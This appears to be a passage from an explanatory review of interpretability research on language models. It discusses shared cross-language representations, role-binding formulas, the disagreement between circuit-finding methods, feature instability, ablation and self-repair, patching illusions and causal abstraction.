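If so, researchers can isolate a change of function by subtraction. To turn a digit sum in Java into a digit product, they take the state for a digit product in Rust and subtract the state for a digit sum in Rust. The Rust part cancels. They do the same in other languages, leaving out Java, then add the average difference to the state of the Java prompt. Christensen and colleagues applied such edits in three tests:

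- **Transport** changes one factor and keeps the rest, as in this example.
- **Installation** supplies a factor that the prompt left open. The prompt might ask for Java without saying what the program should do.
- **Composition** starts from a prompt that specifies neither function nor language, and adds separately calculated edits for both.

An edit succeeded only if the program passed six automatic checks and showed the intended factor. The researchers never used Python as the target, because the models write Python by default.

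Edits from other languages generally worked nearly as well as edits from the target language itself. This held in two Gemma 4 models, Qwen3.6-27B and RWKV-7, which passes information forward in a running memory instead of looking back at earlier tokens. Pythia-6.9B, an older model without extensive training on code, showed no such reuse. Composing function and language also worked well, but adding strategy as a third factor was much harder. For comparison, the researchers tried random edits of the same size and edits towards a wrong value.

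The four functions in these tests are very similar, since each goes through the digits of a number and either adds them, multiplies them, counts the even ones or adds their squares. The donor and target prompts also used the same wording. Rewording lowered the success rate, though most edits still worked. A harder test used edits for modifiers such as "square the result", calculated only from other functions, languages and wordings. These succeeded in 111 of 160 cases in RWKV-7 but only 48 of 160 in Gemma-4-31B, while none of the control edits produced the target program. In 48 of RWKV-7's 49 failures, the program visibly applied the modifier, but incorrectly.

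Christensen and colleagues also tested whether the stored state is just a copy of the prompt. They showed each model one example program, saved the state at the ending, and placed it in a prompt that contained no example and asked for another language. Of the states that had let the model write the program without seeing the example, 93% to 100% worked in the new prompt, depending on the model. When the language stayed the same, Gemma-4-31B repeated a visible example word for word in 39 of 40 cases, but with the example blocked it wrote a correct program in 31 of 40 cases and never repeated the example. RWKV-7, however, repeated the example in 35 of 40 cases even from an installed state, so in that model the state can preserve the exact text.

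The factors are not perfectly separate. When the researchers moved a strategy from Haskell, a language with a very different style, into a prompt for Java, the model wrote valid Java in a somewhat Haskell-like style. Averaging over several languages removes such traces, but it can also remove details of the function. One invented function added 1 to each digit of a number and then summed the results. In Gemma-4-31B, the average state for this function produced an ordinary digit sum in all ten languages.

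### When a network has no need to store a shared state

Christensen and colleagues suggest that models learn shared representations because sharing saves space. Suppose 20 programming languages share a mechanism that takes 10 dimensions to represent, and each language needs 5 more of its own. A model needs 20 × (10 + 5) = 300 dimensions in total if it represents the mechanism separately for each language, but only 10 + 20 × 5 = 110 if it represents the mechanism once.

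They tested the idea on small transformers trained on artificial sequences. Each sequence combined one of three "functions", which determined the pattern of symbols, with one of eight "languages", which determined how some of the symbols were written. The standard ending was a run of blank tokens. One version of the transformer could attend only to the current position and the seven before it, while the other had dense attention over the whole sequence so far.

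Both versions predicted the sequences to within 0.001 nats of the optimum, but the composition test succeeded in 99% of trials with the short window and only 9% with dense attention. The dense model failed because it had stored almost nothing at the blanks for an edit to change. Once it could no longer look back at the description, it passed only 8% of trials, even when the description specified the right function and language.

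Christensen and colleagues point out that the dense model might still have a reusable representation at the description itself. But the experiment shows that the pressure to predict well is not enough to produce a shared state at a particular place. The short-window model had to pass the information forward before it left the window, while the dense model could retrieve it later.

Something similar may explain why the edits that had worked in the Gemma and Qwen models mostly failed in Mistral-Small-3.2. Christensen and colleagues reply that Mistral's shared representations may be elsewhere. That is reasonable, but it makes the general claim hard to refute, because researchers can respond to any failure by looking in another place. The claim would be stronger if it predicted from a model's design where its shared representations should be.

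### Words stored with their roles

Adding patterns together loses information about how they are arranged. If a model represented "cats chase dogs" as the sum of a vector for each word, it would represent "dogs chase cats" identically. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem. A model could learn separate features for cats as subject and cats as object, but it would need a feature for every combination of word and role.

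McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested a solution that Paul Smolensky, one of the paper's authors, proposed decades ago. It gives each word a vector *f* and each role a vector *r*, and multiplies every number in one by every number in the other. The result is a table, written *f* ⊗ *r*. The tables for all the words are added up, then converted into a single vector:

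representation = *W*(Σ *f*ᵢ ⊗ *r*ᵢ) + *b*

For example, let cats be (1, 0) and dogs (0, 1), and let subject be (1, 0) and object (0, 1). Without the verb, "cats chase dogs" becomes a table with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), and "dogs chase cats" becomes a table with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). The same four vectors now give different results for the two sentences.

To test whether networks use this format, the researchers fitted the formula to a network's activations, replaced the real activations with the formula's output, and checked whether the network still worked. In seven language models, including GPT-2 XL, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-27B, they studied the vector at the full stop after a sentence. A separate network trained to reconstruct simple sentences from that vector also reconstructed them perfectly from the formula's version. But, as with a probe, this doesn't show that the language model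 itself uses the information.

They addressed this with GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI. They gave it six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and grammar, and in every layer they replaced its vectors for the varying parts of the input with vectors from the formula. The formula's vector for each token also included the earlier tokens, with roles such as "adjective describing the object". GPT-OSS then answered almost as accurately as before. The largest drop, in arithmetic, was 2.36 percentage points. Versions of the formula that gave every word the same role did worse on all six tasks.

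Researchers can also use the formula to make precise edits. Given "The spy helped the clever poet", they can subtract "clever" as a description of the object and add it back as a description of the subject. The model should then behave as if it had read "The clever spy helped the poet". McCoy and colleagues tried 31 types of edit, including swapping two numbers in a calculation and moving a letter from one list to another in a computer program. On average, 90.3% of the edits had the intended effect.

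These results could still come from a separate pattern for each combination of word and role. To test this, McCoy and colleagues refitted the formula without certain combinations, such as the letter C in third place, and tried it on inputs that contained them. If a network stored each combination separately, the formula could do no better than match the missing items to their places at random, which would be right one time in six with three missing combinations. It did much better for almost every network, although not for GPT-OSS on arithmetic. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) reports a similar result for nouns in new roles, using models that represent a whole sentence as one vector.

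The method requires researchers to guess the right roles in advance, which is feasible for templated sentences but much harder for ordinary text. A successful substitution also doesn't prove that the network uses exactly those roles, because a detailed set of roles can reproduce a simpler one. The study doesn't explain which parts of the network produce these patterns or how later parts use them.

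GPT-OSS seems to store a word's identity mostly at the word itself and to spread the structure of the sentence over many positions. When McCoy and colleagues changed a word's identity, editing the vectors at that word alone worked almost as well as editing every token that should change under the formula. Editing only that word was much less effective when they changed its role.

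## Whether the parts found depend on the method

Researchers who favour circuits, regions or shared representations tend to use different methods. Path patching usually finds attention heads because heads are what researchers usually patch. A localiser finds whichever neurons respond most to the chosen contrast. McCoy and colleagues had to guess the roles before fitting their formula. Some of the disagreement about what the components are could therefore come from the methods. If a component really exists, another researcher using another reasonable method should be able to find it.

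### Two methods applied to the same models

The most direct test is in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, by Michael Li and Nishant Subramani. They studied five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters: Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, each with and without extra training to follow instructions, and Qwen3 4B. The six tasks were two-digit addition, logical expressions such as "true and (false or true)", the name task of Wang and colleagues, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of science exam questions.

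Both methods that Li and Subramani used estimate the effect of patching each part from gradients, as the attribution patching of Han and colleagues does. A gradient measured at a single point can be misleading, because it may be close to zero there even though the part matters. EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) therefore averages the gradient over five points between the original prompt and an altered one. RelP (relevance patching) calculates the gradient with simplified rules that, among other things, hold the attention patterns fixed.

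Li and Subramani applied both methods to units of two sizes. The larger units were attention heads and whole MLPs, of which each model has between 234 and 1,188. The smaller ones were single MLP neurons, of which each has between 229,376 and 350,208. The main analysis went as follows:

1. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, take the 10% of units with the highest scores. These are the example's circuit.
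2. Put every unit that appears in at least half of the examples' circuits into the task's circuit.
3. Calculate what share of each example's circuit belongs to the task's circuit, and average this over the examples.
4. Set the units in the task's circuit to zero and measure accuracy on 200 new examples. Do the same with random units from outside the circuit, matched in number and type.

Li and Subramani call the result of step 3 "reuse", but it compares examples of a single task, so "consistency", which they also use, is a clearer name. From step 4 they calculate a circuit's necessity:

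necessity = (accuracy without the random units − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model

If a model scores 90% intact, 60% with random units removed, and 15% with the circuit removed, the circuit's necessity is (60 − 15) / 90 = 50%. The baseline is the score with random units removed because removing a large part of a model lowers its score regardless of what that part does.

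For heads and MLPs, the median consistency was 88.6% with EAP-IG and 78.4% with RelP. For neurons, it was 3.9% and 4.5%, respectively. A researcher studying heads and MLPs would conclude that a model uses the same circuit for nearly every example of a task, while one studying neurons would conclude that it hardly ever does. The neuron figures are still above chance, because if each example's 10% of neurons were chosen at random, almost no neuron would appear in half of the examples. Ablating the few neurons that did recur also harmed performance on most tasks much more than ablating random ones.

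Some of the variation between examples may be real. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* points out that the usual procedure returns one circuit per task even if the model handles different examples in different ways. A single circuit can combine two mechanisms and still reproduce the model's behaviour about as well as circuits found separately for each mechanism.

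The two methods also identified different parts as important. Li and Subramani measured this with the Jaccard overlap (units in both circuits divided by units in at least one), as Han and colleagues did. On the same model and task, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits overlapped by only 0.23 for heads and MLPs, and 0.16 for neurons. Switching methods changed the head-and-MLP circuits more than switching tasks did, since EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56.

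This makes it hard to treat published circuits as a catalogue of a model's parts. The disagreement is partly defensible, because the methods estimate the effects of slightly different experiments. In Li and Subramani's setup, RelP estimates the effect of copying activations from the original prompt into a run on the altered one, while EAP-IG averages over the path between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda's "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit showed that noising and denoising can pick out different parts even when both are done correctly. But the heads and MLPs that RelP picks also seem to matter less. Its head-and-MLP circuits had an average necessity of 11%, compared with 56% for EAP-IG's, so removing RelP's circuits did only slightly more harm than removing random units. Gemma 2 2B has just 234 heads and MLPs, so researchers could patch each one directly on a sample of prompts and see which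 method's estimates were closer to the measured effects.

### How much overlap to expect by chance

If two circuits each contain a random 10% of a model's parts, any given part has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 of being in both and 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.01 = 0.19 of being in at least one. The expected Jaccard overlap is therefore about 0.01 / 0.19 = 0.05, so overlaps of 0.23 and 0.56 are both well above chance.

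The methods don't select all kinds of parts equally often. MLPs make up about 4% of the attention heads and MLPs in Llama-3.2-3B, but as much as 41% of its circuits. In the two Gemma models, they make up over 93% of the EAP-IG circuits. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLPs, and a circuit containing 10% of its heads and MLPs has about 23 parts. If two circuits each contained 23 of the 26 MLPs, chosen at random, they would share about 20 and have an overlap of about 0.79. A high overlap between tasks may therefore show only that the method strongly favours MLPs.

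Even if the overlap is real, the tasks may not share a function. A part can appear in every circuit just because the model can do almost nothing without it. Li and Subramani tested for this by ablating each task's circuit and measuring accuracy on all six tasks. Their "specificity gap" is the drop in a task's accuracy from removing its own circuit, minus the average drop from removing another task's circuit. For heads and MLPs, the gap was 0.7 percentage points with EAP-IG and 5.4 with RelP. The EAP-IG result means that removing another task's circuit did about as much harm as removing the task's own. For neurons, the gap was 29.4 points with EAP-IG and 26.8 with RelP. The name task was an exception, since removing its neuron circuit did not affect its accuracy.

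In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 parts (14 MLPs and three attention heads) belonged to the EAP-IG circuits of all six tasks. One of these heads gave 7.9 times as much attention to the marker at the start of the text as to the rest of the prompt, a pattern common in heads that have nothing useful to copy. Knowing that addition and the name task both involve this head doesn't help explain how the model does either. The other two heads attended to relevant words in every task, so they may perform a general function, but Li and Subramani present this as preliminary.

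They also removed only the parts that belonged to one task's circuit but not another's. In most cases this harmed other tasks at least as much as the task whose circuit was targeted. For addition, however, the models lost 95% of their accuracy on sums and 25% on the other tasks. Studying large units can therefore reveal a fairly specific mechanism, at least for some tasks.

Li and Subramani accept that models may have general mechanisms that many tasks reuse, but they argue that overlap between tasks is equally consistent with the shared components being generally important. The same objection applies to the 78% overlap that Merullo and colleagues found, though not to their repair experiment. The results may also differ for larger models or more complex tasks, since the largest model tested had 4 billion parameters and no task required several steps or a long answer.

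### Features that change between training runs

Heads and MLPs seem too coarse to distinguish tasks, while neurons vary too much between examples. Li and Subramani tested features from sparse autoencoders as a compromise in Gemma 2 2B. The features were only slightly more consistent than neurons and about as specific, with an average gap of 28.3% of the intact model's accuracy, compared with 29.7% for neurons.

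The features a sparse autoencoder finds also depend on its own training. It starts from random weights, and two runs on the same activations can produce different lists of features. In a large model, many lists may reconstruct the activations almost equally well, and the starting weights can then affect which one training produces.

The length of the list also affects which features are found. A longer list can split one feature into several, such as a punctuation feature into separate ones for commas and full stops. A narrow feature can also absorb some of a general feature's cases, so a feature for words beginning with "a" might not activate on "apple". Li and Subramani cite these problems, and the inconsistency of features, as reasons to rely mainly on heads, MLPs and neurons. Researchers can't resolve these problems by checking whether the features look interpretable, because autoencoders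 trained on networks with random weights can also produce interpretable-looking features.

This instability is a serious problem if researchers treat a list of features as an inventory of a model's concepts. It matters less for a feature they have tested by intervention. Lindsey and colleagues swapped Texas features for California ones, and what they found would still hold after another training run. But that run might have divided Texas into different features, so the experiment doesn't show that the boundaries between features exist in the model itself.

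### Dividing the weights instead

An autoencoder describes the results of a computation. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, instead divided up the weights that perform it. They used a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, and wrote each of its weight matrices as a sum:

*W* = *u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each piece *uv*ᵀ responds to one direction, *v*, in its input and writes one direction, *u*, to its output. The last term, Δ, is the part of the matrix that the pieces don't account for, and training keeps it small. A matrix can have more pieces than it has rows or columns, so the method can find mechanisms that work on features in superposition.

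A matrix can be written as a sum of pieces in infinitely many ways, so the method needs further conditions to choose among them. It searches for pieces such that, for any given input, all but a few can be removed without changing the model's output.

Braun and colleagues require the output to stay the same when they wholly or partly remove the unneeded pieces in any combination. Removing them all at once would be too weak a test. If one piece adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, so the test would count both as unused, even though removing either one alone would change the logit by 5. There are far too many combinations to try, so during training an algorithm searches for the ones that change the output most.

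Some of the resulting pieces in the attention layers span several heads. If these are the model's real mechanisms, studies that count shared heads may be using the wrong unit and could miss a mechanism spread thinly over many heads. Braun and colleagues also report less feature splitting than with transcoders. As a further test, they used their understanding of the pieces to edit how the model predicts emoticons, and the edit worked as intended.

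This approach removes some arbitrary choices but introduces others. The training combines five objectives, one of which favours simple pieces. Braun and colleagues aren't confident that they measured simplicity in the best way, and with a different measure the training might divide the weights differently. They also assume that a model doesn't use all its mechanisms on every input. If it did, there would be no separate parts to find. The model they studied is more than a hundred times smaller than Llama-3.1-8B, in which Feucht and colleagues found the addition mechanism.

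### Agreeing on neurons but not on their jobs

Neurons are part of a network's design, so two researchers who study them start with the same list of parts. This is one attraction of Cammarata's argument that most neurons have one main function. But researchers can still disagree about what that function is.

The cat-and-car neuron in InceptionV1 was the standard example of a polysemantic neuron. Cammarata now thinks it detects V shapes. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that it also responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Only the description of the neuron has changed since 2020. The new description is better because it predicts responses to images that have nothing to do with cats or cars.

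Neel Nanda objects that Cammarata defines a single job too loosely, which matters because a broad enough description can cover almost any set of examples. One neuron in a language model first responded to "iy", then to "diy" and eventually to "do it yourself". Cammarata regards the later responses as related offshoots of the first, but a stricter researcher could reasonably count two jobs. Cammarata also estimates that about 7% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have two related jobs (treating positive and negative activations separately) and that 2% to 4% remain unexplained. The essay acknowledges that these figures would change with the threshold for counting weak activations.

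The same neuron can also look different depending on whether researchers examine its inputs or its outputs. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that makes "John" more likely in texts about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John. The neuron promotes the same name in both contexts, although its inputs alone might suggest two unrelated jobs. Both descriptions can be accurate, because one covers what activates the neuron and the other covers its effect on the output.

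Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers. This makes it more likely that researchers working on different layers would give similar outputs the same label. In Part 2 of the same work, Shone and Dunlap report that neurons steer models about as well as trained methods but usually detect harmful text less well than trained classifiers.

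A more demanding check is whether a description predicts what a neuron does. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had AI agents describe neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and then tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A judge model used a description to predict whether the neuron would activate in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
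- They ablated neurons and supplied activations simulated from the descriptions instead. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the damage that a perfect simulation could have repaired.
- Text written to activate the neurons did so more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% is less impressive than it sounds, because random text will rarely resemble whatever the neuron responds to. The simulation is much better evidence, since it required the descriptions to predict when and how strongly the neuron activates. It still doesn't show that a description is unique, because two different descriptions could make similar predictions. Tigges and colleagues also say that some neurons really are polysemantic.

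Even if individual neurons are readable, an account of a model built from them might not be, because the model may need too many of them for each token. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sends each token to only a few of its many small MLPs, called experts. When Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts, the loss rose by 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons 23 models need per token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

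A list of 286,000 neurons would not explain much even if every label were accurate. According to Hindustan Times, Nanda worries that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. A neuron with an innocent label could combine with others to contribute to something dangerous. Researchers with readable neurons would have an agreed set of small parts, but would still have to work out which groups of neurons form a functional component.

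### Several circuits for one behaviour

Researchers who agree on the units and the tests may still find that several groups pass. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied this in networks small enough for them to check every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, a logical operation that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. They tried both of the strategies that interpretability researchers commonly use:

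- **Find the circuit, then interpret it.** They looked for parts of the network that could compute XOR alone, and then for logical operations that matched the neurons' activations. Many different circuits worked perfectly, and each one had several valid interpretations.
- **Choose an algorithm, then find it.** They looked for neurons that corresponded to an algorithm's intermediate steps, so that changing the neurons always affected the output as the algorithm predicted. They tested only two algorithms, and both matched perfectly, each in more than one place.

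Two explanations of the same network can both pass the usual tests perfectly and still conflict. For example, one way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Another is to check whether only the first input is true or only the second is. The intermediate steps are different, so a researcher who wants to know how a network computes XOR needs a further test that can tell the two methods apart.

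XOR has only four inputs, so there are few chances to catch a wrong explanation. However, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that the number of valid explanations in the experiments of Méloux and colleagues grew greatly with the size of the network. The paper also finds evidence of several valid circuits for the same behaviour in Pythia language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

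If a model's preference for an answer is roughly a sum of contributions from many connections, different sets of connections can have the same total effect. Suppose ten connections each add 0.5 to the logit difference, and a total of 2 is enough to produce the right answer. Any four of them would be enough, so two researchers could each find a circuit of four connections with none in common. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves more generally that if the model's behaviour is approximately linear near the inputs in question, several circuits with little overlap can all be faithful to the same task.

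How often alternative circuits exist seems to depend on the model's confidence. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of particular groups of neurons in language models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. This is plausible, since many small changes can alter the answer when two candidates are nearly tied. A circuit for a confident answer may therefore be somewhat more trustworthy.

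### Which alternatives count against a component

The parts of a circuit can be real even if other circuits exist. Each circuit may be able to do the job alone, like each kidney in Cummins's example. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares this to degeneracy in biology, in which structurally different elements perform the same function.

In the example of the ten connections, all ten contribute to the answer, so it is a mistake to treat four of them as the whole mechanism just because they are sufficient. Researchers can detect this mistake by removing the four from the full model, where the logit difference would fall only from 5 to 3. Wang and colleagues ran a more thorough version of this test and found that their own circuit was incomplete. Braun and colleagues build a similar requirement into training, where their method must preserve the output under many combinations of removals.

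But redundancy can't explain why several interpretations fit the *same* circuit. If two interpretations assign different logical operations to the same neurons, researchers need some further basis for choosing between them. Méloux and colleagues discuss stricter criteria and the use of several complementary kinds of evidence. They also consider a pragmatic answer, in which an explanation only has to predict the network's behaviour or allow researchers to control it. Cummins could easily accept that answer, since he holds that a part has a function only relative to an analysis, but it would not satisfy someone who thinks that a component exists independently of the analysis.

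Very different methods have found some of the same components. Olsson and colleagues identified induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random tokens, and Wang and colleagues found them while tracing the name circuit back from its output. Braun and colleagues mention that earlier work on dividing weights also identified them, in a transformer trained on a toy version of the task. The toy model was an easy case because the researchers knew what to expect. Still, it is much harder to attribute induction heads to the quirks of one method than it is for a circuit that appears with EAP-IG and mostly disappears with RelP.

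## What experiments can prove about a part's function

Even when several methods find the same part, researchers have to show what it does. The weakest evidence is a correlation between the part's activity and some property of the input. Removing the part gives better evidence, and changing it so that the network should produce a particular new answer gives better evidence still, though all three can mislead.

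### Reading a property from the activations

A probe can detect dog heads one layer before the network has a dog-head detector, as in the example from Olah above. Suppose the earlier layer has separate detectors for snouts, fur and eyes, and each has an activation of 1 when its target is present and 0 otherwise. A probe that adds the three activations and outputs "dog head" when the total exceeds 2.5 will be right about nearly every photograph. But the probe is combining the activations itself, which the network doesn't do until the next layer. If the network's own detector also requires the parts to be in the right places, the probe could label a picture with the eyes below the snout as a dog head when the detector would not.

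Olah warns more generally that a researcher who starts with a hypothesis and looks for support will often find some, even if the hypothesis is wrong, because much of what a network computes is correlated with any plausible hypothesis about it.

### Removing a part

Ablation shows whether a behaviour depends on a part, which a probe cannot do. To see how much this reveals about the part's function, Jonas and Kording's *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017) applied neuroscience methods to the chip in an early Atari games console. Engineers understand this chip completely, and an accurate simulation of its 3,510 transistors can run the original games. Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall would still start.

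Jonas and Kording disabled individual transistors in a simulated microprocessor and checked whether each of three video games would still start. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, disabling any of another 1,560 stopped all three games, and disabling any of the remaining 385 stopped one or two. A transistor that stops only Donkey Kong is not specific to that game, though the usual reasoning would label it a Donkey Kong transistor. The transistors form simple circuits, such as adders, and whether a game needs a particular transistor to start is weak evidence of what its circuit does. Jonas and Kording also doubt that the pattern would generalise to other games.

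The experiment went wrong because a game involves too many operations. Jonas and Kording suggest that disabling transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single mathematical operation. Many ablation studies of language models have the same weakness because they test abilities like "social reasoning", which is closer to a whole game than to an operation like addition.

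They also describe a demanding standard for understanding a part, which is to know its inputs, outputs and the transformation between them well enough to build a synthetic replacement. Olah and colleagues came close to meeting it when they built a curve detector by hand. Ablation alone doesn't reveal a part's inputs, its outputs or the transformation between them. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* imagines a neuropsychologist who studies a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows. She correctly concludes that the display needs the video card, but she still doesn't know how a computer works.

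### When other parts make up for the loss

An important part can also seem unimportant when researchers remove it. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured the importance of each layer in a model with 7 billion parameters as it completed 1,209 factual statements, such as the name of the sport that Honus Wagner played. They used two measures:

- **Direct effect:** how much the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's preferred answer.
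- **Total effect:** how much that logit changes when the layer's output is replaced with its output on other prompts.

In most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because removing a layer also deprives later layers of information. When McGrath and colleagues removed attention layer 18 in one example, attention layer 20 contributed much more to the answer. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads.

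Late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the model's preferred token, also compensated by lowering it less when the attention layer promoting that token was missing. In the middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Ablating a layer that directly added 2 to the logit would therefore reduce it by only about 0.6.

A total effect of zero can have two opposite explanations. A later part might always cancel what the first part writes, so that the first part never affects the answer. Or the later part might do nothing until the first part is ablated, and then make the same contribution in its place. Ablating the first part gives the same result in both cases, so researchers also need to measure what each part contributes in the intact model.

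Wang and colleagues suggested that the backup heads in GPT-2 came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random units. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so there must be another cause. They speculate that training itself sometimes breaks parts of a network, which would favour networks that still work when a part fails. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) attributes part of self-repair to rescaling rather than to backup parts. Before computing the logits, a model rescales the residual stream to a standard size, so if an ablation shrinks the stream, everything left in it counts for more.

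### What to put in a removed part's place

The replacement value can also change the result. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) tried to shrink a model to the parts needed for one task, and had to keep more parts when it replaced the others with zeros than with their averages. Zeros can disrupt later parts, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that the task needs an irrelevant part.

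An average can also be a value the part never produces. If a head outputs 0 on nine texts out of ten and 10 on the tenth, its average output is 1. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) compares these choices with using whichever constant harms the model least. Any remaining damage is then more likely to come from losing the part's information than from an awkward replacement.

### A patch that opens a new pathway

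Patching a whole part avoids some of these problems, because the replacement is a value the part produces on another text. But researchers who study features often patch only one direction within a part and leave the rest unchanged. The resulting combination of values may never occur in normal use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this kind of patching can make a direction look important when the model doesn't use it.

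They give the example of a network that copies its input *x* to its output *y* through three hidden units:

- *h*₁ = *x*, *h*₂ = 0, *h*₃ = *x*
- *y* = 2*h*₂ + *h*₃

Only *h*₃ carries the signal. The first unit varies with the input but has no connection to the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but its value never changes.

Suppose a researcher patches from a run with input 5, where the hidden activations are (5, 0, 5), into a run with input 1, where they are (1, 0, 1). Patching *h*₃ alone gives (1, 0, 5), and the output becomes 5, as it should. The researcher could instead patch along the diagonal direction halfway between *h*₁ and *h*₂. The two runs differ by 4 in *h*₁ and not at all in *h*₂, so this patch adds 2 to each. The activations become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This patch also gives the correct output, although it changes only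 a unit with no connection to the output and another that is always 0 without patching.

Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small on Wang and colleagues' name task. They looked for a direction that represents which of the two names comes first, using distributed alignment search, which adjusts a direction until patching along it changes the answers as intended. They searched the MLP of layer 8, which Wang and colleagues had found to contribute very little, and the residual stream after that layer.

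| What the patch replaced | Fall in logit difference | Answers changed to the other name |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| One direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A fall of more than 100% means that the model now prefers the wrong name on average. In the first two rows, replacing everything in the MLP slightly increased the model's preference for the right name, yet replacing a single direction in it removed nearly half of that preference, which is a warning sign. Most of the single direction's effect disappeared when Makelov and colleagues removed the part of it that cannot influence the MLP's output. The residual-stream direction passed the same check.

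Every MLP can contain such directions. In GPT-2 small, an MLP's last matrix turns 3,072 activations into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activations don't affect anything later. Makelov and colleagues argue that the same mechanism explains why editing a fact in a language model can succeed even in a layer that doesn't seem to store the fact.

### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of distributed alignment search, accept most of Makelov et al.'s measurements but reject the word "illusion". They regard these cases as facts about the network's geometry, because activations can vary with the input along directions that later layers ignore.

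They also argue that the test for an illusion rejects good explanations. In the three-unit network, the direction *h*₃ is obviously the right one, but part of it cannot influence the output. They calculate that with this part removed, the patch raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would classify *h*₃ as an illusion too.

This calculation is less damaging than it looks, because it leaves the remaining direction at its shortened length. Patching fully along that direction, as Makelov and colleagues describe, gives activations of (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5, so *h*₃ passes. But the diagonal direction also passes, because in a network with a single output the connected part of any direction points the same way. The three-unit network is therefore useful for illustrating how a patch can mislead, but not for checking whether the proposed test catches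 such patches.

Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. They consider changing 4.2% of the answers, in a model that gets 91.6% right, a failure to find anything. The logit difference can also fall by a large proportion without changing any answers. For example, it halves if the probability of the right name drops from 50.5% to 50.25%. Makelov and colleagues defend their measure by arguing that several parts usually contribute to an answer, and three parts with this effect would together reverse it.

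According to Wu and colleagues, the experiments on facts had a simpler flaw. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and then tested it on the same pair. A direction found this way may only insert the desired answer. Wu and colleagues recommend training a direction on many examples and testing it on different ones.

When they repeated the search on the name task, they too found the position of the names in the residual stream after layer 8, where 70% of answers changed as predicted, and hardly at all in the MLP, where 4% did. The two sides largely agree about where the model stores this information, but disagree about what to call a direction that works for the wrong reason. Either way, anyone trying to find functional components needs to support a successful patch along a direction with evidence that the model uses that direction in ordinary runs.

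### Testing a network against an algorithm

Researchers can use *causal abstraction* to test more precisely whether a part stores a particular step of a calculation. They compare the network with a simpler algorithm. If the network carries out that algorithm, changing a step in the algorithm should have the same effect as changing the matching step in the network.

A common test case asks whether two pairs of items are alike in the same way:

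answer = ((*a* = *b*) = (*c* = *d*))

The answer is true if both pairs match or neither does. One algorithm calculates whether the first pair matches (*left*), then whether the second pair matches (*right*), and compares the two.

Suppose that a researcher suspects that certain activations store *left*. She runs the network on two inputs:

| Input | *left* | *right* | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A A B C | true | false | false |
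| D E F F | false | true | false |

She then runs the network on the first input again, but replaces the suspected activations with those from the second. In the algorithm, *left* becomes false and *right* stays false, so the answer should now be true. Neither original run gave that answer, so the patch cannot have copied it from the second run. This experiment is called an interchange intervention. She repeats it with many pairs of inputs and reports how often the network's answer matches the algorithm's.

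The activations for *left* don't have to be a fixed set of neurons. An *alignment map* translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables and back. The simplest map assigns neurons to variables. Distributed alignment search uses a linear map, which can assign directions in activation space instead. The definition of causal abstraction also allows more complicated maps.

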